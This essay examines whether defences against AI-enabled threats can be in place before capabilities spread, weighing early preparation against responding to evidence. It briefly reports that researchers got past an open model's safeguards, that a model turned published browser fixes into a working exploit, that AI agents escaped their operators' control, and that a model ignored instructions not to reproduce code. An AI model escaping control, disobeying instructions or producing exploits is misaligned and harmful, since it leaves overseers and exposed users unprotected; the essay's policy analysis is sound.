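# Can defences against AI-enabled threats be ready in time?

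## What it means for a defence to arrive in time

Advances in artificial intelligence make some attacks easier and some accidents more likely. Defences are possible against many of these dangers, but each takes time to build and more time to bring into use. People disagree about whether that work has to start before a dangerous capability exists or can wait until somebody has seen it. Cybersecurity provided a clear example in 2026.

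In April of that year the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is working code that uses a flaw in software to break into a system. Anthropic restricted the model to chosen defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About four months later, in August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Anthropic tested both models on ExploitBench, a public test built on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according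 to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. In the meantime, an attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from fixes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had published but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who merely loaded a web page. Suppose that the whole job, from the first search for flaws to the last important installation, takes a year. Work that began with Mythos Preview in April 2026 would then finish in April 2027, about eight months after a model of similar skill became free to download.

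### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. GLM-5.3 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), run it and modify it. Its developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its availability to almost anyone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 at the upper end of that range.

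The lag refers to a fixed level of skill, not to the gap between the leading models and the rest. GLM-5.3 trailed the newest American models when it came out. It completed three of 13 simulated attacks set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and not identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But a company whose network is vulnerable to the weaker model is still at risk, even if other models are more capable. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets" for this reason. A government that wants to follow the frontier can watch a few very expensive computing clusters. A fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so the number of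 people a government would have to watch keeps growing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

*Lead time* is the time from starting work on a defence to having it in use where people need it. The definition includes deployment because the Firefox users in the experiment were exposed to flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. *Warning time* is the time from when people know a capability is coming and begin to prepare to when it first appears. It is negative if they notice the capability only after it has appeared. A forecast that nobody acts on adds no warning time. Toner judged that a clear forecast already existed for models that help novices create known pathogens,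 partly because of companies' own trials, and concluded that work on countermeasures should start. Under this definition, any warning time began only when somebody took that advice.

The timing of a defence works differently for two kinds of harm. *Misuse* is harm that people do with AI, such as a criminal gang breaking into a hospital's network. *Loss of control* is harm that AI systems do while acting outside their developers' authority.

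### Three kinds of defence

Some defences limit access to a model. Developers can keep its parameters private, release the model in stages, or admit only vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Developers can also guard the parameters against theft.

Safeguards are measures on or around a model that prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer running the model. Once the parameters are public, AISI notes, monitoring, filtering and bans can no longer cover every copy, and users can often undo the training that made a model refuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's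 developer, so that figure deserves some caution. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government bodies, found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

The remaining defences build *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whatever its source. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to adapting to a warmer climate, as distinct from cutting emissions. They group adaptations by the stage at which they interrupt a harm, using the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details out of reach. It can make the attempt fail by training staff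 and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, it can reduce the damage, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. None of these measures depends on which model wrote the email, so they still work after an equivalent model has spread. They also don't restrict legitimate users, whereas a model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder students and medical researchers as well as would-be attackers.

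Resilience probably has the longest lead times, though. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that an attacker who exploits an existing weakness needs less planning and coordination than a defender who must cover many systems at once. The argument is general and includes no durations. It fits the browser case well enough, because the attacker needed one working exploit while the defence needed an update on millions of machines.

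### The timing condition

Count time in months from the day a capability first appears in a leading model. If warning time is W and lead time is L, work on the defence starts at −W and the defence is in use at L − W. If the diffusion lag is D, and policy delays the spread by a further P, the capability reaches almost anyone at D + P. The defence is in time if it is in use by then, so L − W must be no greater than D + P. Moving W to the other side gives the condition:

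> lead time ≤ warning time + diffusion lag + any delay bought by policy

If a defence has a lead time of 12 months, and there is no warning, no policy delay and a lag of four to seven months, the right-hand side is four to seven months and the defence arrives five to eight months late. To close the gap, defenders must start five to eight months before the capability appears, governments and developers must delay its spread by that long, or the early start and the delay must together add up to five to eight months.

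| Situation | Warning time | Diffusion lag | Policy delay | Months available | Result for a 12-month defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work starts when the capability appears | 0 | 4–7 | 0 | 4–7 | 5–8 months late |
| Defenders notice three months afterwards | −3 | 4–7 | 0 | 1–4 | 8–11 months late |
| Work starts six months early | 6 | 4–7 | 0 | 10–13 | From 2 months late to 1 month early |
| Work starts eight months early | 8 | 4–7 | 0 | 12–15 | In time |
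| Four months' warning and a four-month delay | 4 | 4–7 | 4 | 12–15 | In time |
| The attacker already holds the frontier model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 months late |

Shortening the lead time by a month helps exactly as much as gaining a month of warning or delaying release by a month. The condition therefore gives no reason to prefer one remedy over another. That choice has to depend on what it takes to gain each month and who can do it.

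Some of the inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The 12 months is an assumed round number, and real defences range from a filter that a developer switches on to the overhaul of a national industry. The lag was measured only for cyber skills, and AISI warns against applying it to other capabilities. It also depends on what counts as having the capability. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models that UK AISI and CAISI cite for comparison succeeded in six and seven. Whether the skill had "spread" by July 2026 depends on whether one success in ten is enough, which it may well be for an attacker who can easily try again.

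The lag can also shrink without warning. Someone may steal or leak a model, as happened with Llama, whose parameters were leaked online a week after Meta made them available to researchers on request. Toner also raises the possibility that someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then appear and spread on the same day, and restrictions on new releases would not affect the copies people already had.

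The length of a delay measures exposure but is a poor guide to damage. If a defence is six months late, almost anyone could have the capability for six months with no defence in place. The damage done in that time depends on how much else an attacker needs. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the Firefox exploit is one step of several, since the attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it. Those further steps give defenders some slack that the condition leaves out. That slack is worth less where a single success could be catastrophic, so a six-month gap might be tolerable for browser flaws but not for an engineered disease. Toner accepts that one AI-aided attack, with a novel bioweapon for example, might kill thousands or millions of people.

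### When there is no lag to count on

Diffusion lag protects people only against those who have to wait for the capability to spread. A company that trains a frontier model has its capabilities from the first day, as does a government that builds, takes control of or steals one, so against them D is zero. Rules about public release do not help, because these attackers do not need a release. The condition becomes lead time ≤ warning time, so a defence that takes 12 months to prepare needs at least 12 months' warning. Slower development would still help, because the capability would first appear later, giving defenders more warning. If the developer works in secret, the warning time may be negative, meaning that defenders learn of the capability only after it exists.

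Loss of control raises a similar problem inside the laboratory. A developer trains and tests its newest model long before anyone outside can use it, and the model can act against the developer's instructions during that time. Defence at that stage depends on the developer's own safeguards, including its means of confining and stopping the system, which have to be working before the first run that needs them. American companies have already had AI agents escape their operators' control, according to The Straits Times, which mentions the incidents as a contrast with Chinese models. Toner leaves loss of control out of her argument about using the lag, and says she is much less hopeful that people could adapt to it over time as they have to earlier technologies.

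Some loss of control does happen after a model is released. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual form, in which people increasingly rely on AI systems to make decisions. A careless user could also run a downloaded model and fail to contain it. Irregular found that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can run, repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after explicit instructions not to, though this disobedience was minor. For these dangers, the lag matters again, as does resilience outside the laboratory.

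The three main views on timing rely on different terms of the condition. People who want to build early rely on warning time. They would start work on the basis of a forecast, before any model has the capability, and accept that some forecasts will be wrong. Those who prefer to respond to evidence rely on a short lead time. If defenders can build and install a fix within months of seeing a danger, the diffusion lag may be long enough, and where it isn't, this group expects the harm before the fix is ready to be bearable. Lambert writes that "humans are good at muddling through problems and patching immediate concerns". The third group relies on the delay that policy can add. It would hold back releases or slow development while defenders use what Toner calls the "adaptation buffer", the diffusion lag seen as a chance to prepare. The views overlap in practice. Toner wants better forecasts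 as well as modest delays, and a delay helps only if somebody is building the defence in the meantime.

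## The case for building defences before the threat exists

People were arguing for an early start long before any AI model could write an exploit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) made an influential case in *Existential Risks*, a paper about disasters that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He argued that people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes because these happened many times, and survivors could see what had gone wrong and do something different. Nobody could do that after an existential disaster, so Bostrom called the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, "unworkable" for such risks. He concluded that people have to foresee these risks, act first and accept the sacrifices involved.

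This argument applies to fewer cases than it may appear to. Bostrom thought humanity could eventually recover even from a conventional world war, however horrible. By that standard, society can also recover when a criminal gang uses AI to break into a hospital's network, and other hospitals can learn from the attack. Trial and error may be a bad way to deal with such gangs, but it is possible.

Bostrom's main example of a threat that could arrive before its defence was molecular nanotechnology, which he thought would eventually allow people to build bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. A malicious person could release them and destroy the biosphere. He judged the destructive robot "considerably easier to develop" than the defence, which would be a kind of immune system for the whole planet. Governments would struggle to control the technology in the meantime,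 because it requires no rare isotopes or large factories. He concluded that there would probably be a "period of vulnerability" in which the weapon was possible and the defence did not yet exist.

In terms of the timing condition, the period of vulnerability is lead time minus the sum of warning time, diffusion lag and policy delay. Bostrom called for early defences, but he also wanted governments to stop the technology from spreading until those defences were in place, by force if a country refused to cooperate. He ruled out waiting for a demonstration of the danger because "it might itself be the end".

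The claim that attack is easier than defence was a judgement about machines that nobody had built, but he had firmer evidence from biology. Shortly before he wrote, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control produced a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not affect humans, but the researchers had accidentally weakened an existing defence, and they soon published their results openly.

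### Protections needed before the invention

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have got rid of those materials, and any inventive science student could soon have worked out the method. Even if only a tiny share of people had wanted to destroy a city, that would have been enough to destroy many.

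In such a case, Bostrom thinks, the general solution is policing that can intercept almost anyone who prepares an attack. A reliable surveillance system for this would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. There might be only hours or days of warning, so the protection would have to be in place before the invention. For example, he imagines a laboratory publishing a result in a scientific journal and a blogger explaining, a week later, how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction.

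International agreements have a similar problem. Bostrom argues that a danger may become clear to everyone only after a defence is needed, because some people will deny the danger and those who understand it may be unable to explain it without spreading instructions for causing it. He cites the Cold War as evidence that recognising a danger isn't enough. Both superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. This is good evidence that a clear threat doesn't guarantee a quick response, but weaker evidence for starting early, since the superpowers had decades to disarm and mostly did not.

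Surveillance can also do harm before the threat appears, which the timing condition leaves out. Bostrom warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which well-meaning people build a system and keep it in reserve, and a later government switches it on against its citizens. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and leaves open whether that would work. He also leaves open whether there is any technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't. A stockpile of masks creates no comparable danger if the threat never comes. Lead time alone therefore can't settle which defences to build early, because some of the slowest to build are also the most dangerous to keep in reserve.

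### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom's 2002 paper also contains a less drastic proposal, *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones come first. He doubted that bans would hold against a technology with large commercial value, but he thought people could influence how fast each technology arrived and in what order. For biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted biological weapons delayed for as long as possible. In 2019 he added that the order matters even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, and that the gap between a dangerous technology and the protection against it should be short. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines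 had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the massive pandemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for research funders and regulators. They include three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons.
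- Defensive technologies leave the source of danger as it is and reduce the harm, as a vaccine does.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The coded locks also show that a safety technology can exist for years without protecting anyone. The United States began to introduce them in the 1960s, but Sandberg notes that the military resented them and took many years to put them into practice. It may even have set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg places methods for making an AI system's goals safe in the same category, and expects disaster if powerful AI arrives before they exist. This is Bostrom's argument applied to loss of control, where the defence has to be ready in the developer's laboratory.

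In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach requires people to be able to anticipate what a technology will do and to affect its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are sometimes possible, and add that the approach can still be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

Past projects suggest that funding can make a technology arrive sooner. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, though they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. In a more ordinary case, years of public support kept solar power going while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a panel has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped.

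Sandberg also points out that building a defence requires less agreement than stopping a weapon. If ten laboratories could each develop something dangerous, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. By the same arithmetic, if ten funders each have a 20% chance of seeing the value of a protective technology, it has an 89% chance of finding a backer. I would trust this only for research, because one foundation can pay for the design of a better air filter, but thousands of building owners have to install it.

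Faster defensive research can also help attackers. The AI model that found thousands of software flaws for defenders through Project Glasswing can also build exploits from them. In biology, some scientists make pathogens more transmissible or otherwise more dangerous to study them, and the findings could be misused or the pathogens could escape. The best response is to ask what an attacker could do with each technology. A mask or an air filter contains no information about how to make a disease, and a sensor that detects a virus contains very little. Sandberg applies the same test to research on enhanced pathogens, and would put the effort into vaccines that work against the whole class being studied.

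The case for building defences early is moderately strong for screening DNA orders, because an attacker who learns what a supplier checks for can try to order something slightly different. Sandberg therefore wants screening that does more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens. The case is weakest for software flaws, where attackers and defenders use the same tool. Bostrom regarded advances that help both sides equally as neutral for security, and in such cases the benefit has to come from giving defenders the tool first.

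### What d/acc adds, and who has paid for it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, introduced a related programme called *d/acc* (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration) in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help people do harm. He also favours technologies that spread power over ones that let a small elite decide for everyone, so his approach is very different from Bostrom's surveillance system.

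The programme covers biological, physical, cyber and information defence. Buterin (2025) reviewed its first year in *d/acc* and pointed to progress on open-source vaccines and growing appreciation of clean indoor air. His examples from information defence include Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

Buterin has funded some of these defences. The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics* describes a $100 million effort, $90 million of it from cryptocurrency he had donated to a charity. He said the money would support better ventilation, air filters and experimental ultraviolet disinfection, as well as work on Covid itself. His fund Balvi also backed PVX-001, an open-source Covid vaccine from the company PopVax. By March 2026 the vaccine was heading for clinical trials in Australia, according to Live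 Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*. Both reports come from the cryptocurrency trade press and give little information about results. A Covid vaccine that reaches trials in 2026 is very late for Covid, so it counts as an early defence only if its methods speed up development of the next vaccine.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) share Bostrom's fears but are pessimistic about defensive acceleration, because biological weapons and some other emerging technologies appear much easier to attack with than to defend against. They favour an international halt to frontier AI development. Bostrom starts from the same premise about attack and defence, but it supports either conclusion, depending on how much longer the defence takes to build. A defence that is slower to build than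 the weapon needs a head start, but if it is slower by decades, or impossible, no realistic head start is enough and only restrictions on the weapon will help. Bostrom acknowledged in 2019 that differential development does not by itself solve vulnerabilities that last for long periods.

Buterin answered, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another. He doubts that warfare as a whole favours the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago, even though cannons defeated castles. That may be true of armies, which fight with many weapons at once, but it is less convincing for a pandemic, because secure software does not help someone who has caught the virus. Buterin does not rely on defence alone. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), his 2025 essay also proposes legal liability for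 AI developers and users, and a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% in an emergency.

### When an early start is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the harm. Let C be the cost of a defence, p the chance that the threat ever appears, and H the damage done during the period of vulnerability if work starts only when the threat does. Building early costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs C + H, but only with probability p. If the early defence works, starting early is cheaper on average when:

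> C < p(C + H), which is the same as H > C(1 − p)/p

Building a defence early against a threat with a 10% chance of appearing is worthwhile only if it would prevent damage of more than nine times its cost. A $100 million programme, for example, would need to prevent more than $900 million of damage. A serious pandemic would easily exceed that threshold, but many frauds and break-ins would not. If the harm is modest and people can recover from it, waiting also lets defenders learn which attacks criminals use.

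For an existential disaster, H has no obvious upper limit, so the inequality holds for almost any threat with any chance of appearing. This strengthens the argument, but it would also justify spending on every disaster that anyone can imagine. Bostrom's list included particle accelerator experiments and the shutdown of a simulated universe. Someone still has to decide which threats are likely enough to deserve limited money.

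Lead time matters just as much. If developers can switch on a filter within the diffusion lag, waiting leaves no period of vulnerability and H is close to zero. The case for building early applies to defences that need years of research, construction or negotiation, and often only to their slow parts. For example, a government could design and test a vaccine factory in advance and choose the vaccine once it knows the disease. Sandberg also cites a rule among security engineers that protection should be built in from the start, because safety technology often has little effect when added to a finished project.

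Foresight is the hardest requirement. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, say inaccurate technology forecasts "are the rule rather than the exception", and the errors tend to be large. Sandberg describes how Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used the work to develop a stealth bomber.

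In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely route to human extinction, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered pathogen. In the 24 years since, nobody is known to have built the self-replicating robots he had in mind, so a planetary shield against them begun in 2002 would have protected nobody so far. His ranking may still prove right, because he was thinking about a century or more.

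Sandberg thinks foresight is more reliable when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with research intended to make a pathogen more transmissible. He thinks steady improvement also helps, since it let people predict that better language models would produce better scams. His clearest case of a well-aimed early defence is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, and the NSA, Google and others are working to replace it before anyone has such a machine. The threat is specific, and few dangers from AI are as well defined. The defence acts directly on the threat, and a failure would expose almost everyone's secrets.

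Suppose an early defence has only a probability q of suiting the threat that arrives. The chance that it proves useful falls from p to pq. With p at 10% and q at 50%, the damage must exceed 19 times the cost instead of nine. A defence that works against many threats is more likely to prove useful, because it helps if any of them appears. Bostrom made this case in 2002 for disease monitoring, stockpiles of treatments and rehearsed quarantine procedures. These help against both natural and engineered pandemics, and he thought more spending on them would probably be worthwhile even without any existential risk.

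A defence can be too broad. Bostrom also recommended superintelligence as protection against a wide range of dangers, although it was on his list of ways humanity could die out. Sandberg warns that the effects of general-purpose technologies are hard to predict, and expects protective technologies to work best when they act directly on the cause of the harm. Cleaning indoor air does this by removing airborne pathogens, and it works whether they came from a bat or a laboratory. Buterin compares it to the way clean water stopped cholera. It would not stop foodborne diseases or cyberattacks, so a government would need several such defences.

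Even a defence with such wide uses can go unbuilt. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin complained that vaccine programmes had stalled after their success against Covid, and that air filtering remained neglected although people agreed in theory that it was important. He said every room should eventually have it.

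## The case for responding as evidence arrives

Money and effort spent on a danger that never arrives are not available for one that does. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built *Searching for Safety* (1988) around this problem. He contrasted anticipation, in which people predict dangers and try to prevent them, with resilience, in which they cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. He generally preferred resilience, because people are bad at predicting which dangers will come. A defence against one predicted danger may be useless against the next, whereas wealth, knowledge and competent organisations help against most dangers.

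Wildavsky also thought that caution could itself do harm. If a regulator blocks a new drug until somebody has proved it harmless, patients lose any benefit it would have brought, and nobody learns how to make it safer. However, he accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger with confidence and know what to do about it. That would justify replacing today's encryption before anyone has a powerful quantum computer, but not building a planetary shield against self-replicating robots.

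In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer uses a similar argument to propose that governments let people experiment with new technologies by default. He says anyone who wants to restrict a technology should first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He thinks courts, existing law and public pressure can deal with most problems as they come up, but he makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. If all four conditions have to hold, the exception is very narrow. It would not cover an engineered pandemic, which would be catastrophic, because nobody can show that one is highly probable in any given year.

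### Slow adoption as time to adapt

The best-known application of this view to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that its effects will unfold over decades, because a better model changes little until companies build products with it and organisations alter how they work. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines.

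They see the same pattern in AI. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made the tests far too easy. If hospitals adopt such tools slowly, a failure like this harms fewer patients, and other hospitals can learn from it. Regulators can also learn from failures, as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, when they introduced circuit breakers to halt trading.

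Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation that supports building early. A car insurer can estimate the chance of an accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Catastrophes caused by AI have no comparable record or exact model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Such differences can change whether an early defence is worth building. If the threat has a 10% chance of appearing, the damage has to exceed nine times the cost of the defence to justify it, but if the chance is 0.1%, the damage has to exceed 999 times the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast turns out to be right.

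Many of those measures have to start before any harm occurs. They include early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom could accept most of that list, but they disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting access to powerful AI on the basis of a forecast. They cautiously favour open model releases because these spread power and give defenders better tools. They admit that open releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change course if the evidence changes.

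### What they said after the cyber advances of 2026

Slow adoption does little to restrain criminals, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. Their argument about jobs depends on the speed of adoption, but "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". So they base their argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can prepare.

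Kapoor and Narayanan cite earlier tools that found software flaws automatically as evidence. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Such tools have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. This is a useful precedent, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that everything went smoothly. When computer worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan think government action could plausibly have reduced the damage, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

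Slow adoption may make matters worse for those institutions. A hospital that wants to use AI to find its own weaknesses has to buy the tools, train its staff and change its procedures, while an attacker only has to download a model. Every month the hospital takes to do this adds a month to the lead time of its defence, so the slow adoption that gives workers time to adapt to AI also leaves hospitals exposed to it for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan partly address this problem by proposing AI-assisted security testing for institutions that can't pay for it, and rewards for people who report flaws in more than just technology companies' products.

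They estimate that publicly available models trail the leading ones by "at most a few months", and conclude that resilience is urgent because restrictions can give defenders so little time. They think a longer delay would require governments to license new models, limit open-weight releases and perhaps limit the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They are less critical of testing models before release, which they say could give defenders more time if governments did it well. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* interprets the same events differently, and urges policymakers to treat Mythos Preview as a national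 security risk that requires urgent action.

The weakest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case is probably its reliance on government. Resilience requires legislators to find money and many agencies to work together, and they admit that the American federal government "isn't exactly well known" for being good at this. In slides on Narayanan's original paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, the answer on catastrophic risks was "We have work to do but we're on track." The essay that followed Mythos Preview sounds less confident. It calls the policy response on resilience underwhelming and warns that governments that neglect resilience may have to fall back on the extraordinary measures it opposes.

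### Work that is better done later

Toby Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, gives a separate argument for waiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he asked which kinds of work people should do early and which they should leave until later. His argument for delay is what he calls *nearsightedness*. A researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may then find that another risk was more important, that regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Somebody who starts later knows more about the threat and wastes less effort. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

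He also gave four reasons to start some work early. Course setting should happen early because people heading in the wrong direction waste less effort if they find out sooner. Self-improvement, such as getting a university degree or making an organisation run better, brings benefits for longer if it happens earlier. Growth means using effort now to obtain more effort later, by investing money or recruiting people. Finally, some work has *serial depth*, meaning that one stage has to finish before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do more research on specific risks in later decades.

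This advice assumed there were decades to spare. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, and he placed most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. If a danger is only three years away, the balance changes a lot, because most of the benefit of growth disappears. Money invested at 3% a year doubles in a little over 23 years but grows by only 9% in three. A movement that grows by 20% a year would be about 95 times larger after 25 years but only 1.7 times larger after three. Nearsightedness also matters less, because people can see a nearby threat more clearly.

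Serial depth, meaning how much of the work has to be done in sequence, then becomes the main constraint. If a defence needs a year each for design, testing and installation, tripling the staff won't get it done in one year, so people have to begin at once. Ord was least certain about this factor, and noted that examples from business seemed to take a couple of years at most. Even that is several times the four to seven months that AISI measured for the spread of cyber skills. His reasoning now favours direct work on dangers that are already visible, though it still favours general preparation for vaguer ones that may be decades away.

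Some readers doubted the advice even on its own assumptions. In comments on the copy that the Global Priorities Project shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one asked whether 25 to 35 years was a long time. Another argued that direct research teaches people things that theorising cannot, and attracts others who want to do it. Ord had already partly accepted this point, acknowledging that early research may be needed to find out whether a risk is credible.

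### Two models of learning about harm

Economists have tried to work out how quickly a society should adopt a technology while it is still learning whether the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. In their model a sector should adopt when:

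> gain from switching now > chance that the disaster strikes now × chance that the sector cannot switch back × value lost if it cannot

The value lost includes both the lasting damage and the output the old technology would have produced. If every sector could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive. Caution is therefore worthwhile in this model because a sector might be unable to switch back.

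Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example with a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually occur, after 20 years on average. They assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. In this example, it is best for full adoption to take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because the loss from a short delay is small compared with the enormous long-run benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman call the model a first attempt and urge caution about its conclusions, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a timetable.

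In this model, the estimated risk falls as time passes without a disaster. Under the example's assumptions, 20 years without one would lower the estimate from 20% to about 8%, while seven months would lower it only to 19.5%. If these assumptions are roughly right, a quiet period as long as the diffusion lag for cyber skills is almost no evidence about whether a disaster is coming.

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the idea that people can learn about harms simply by waiting. He calls this "lab learning" because it could happen without anybody using the technology. But some harms are hard to assess without real use, and Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives the costs of misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement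 of workers as examples. For such harms, slowing adoption also slows the learning that was supposed to justify the delay.

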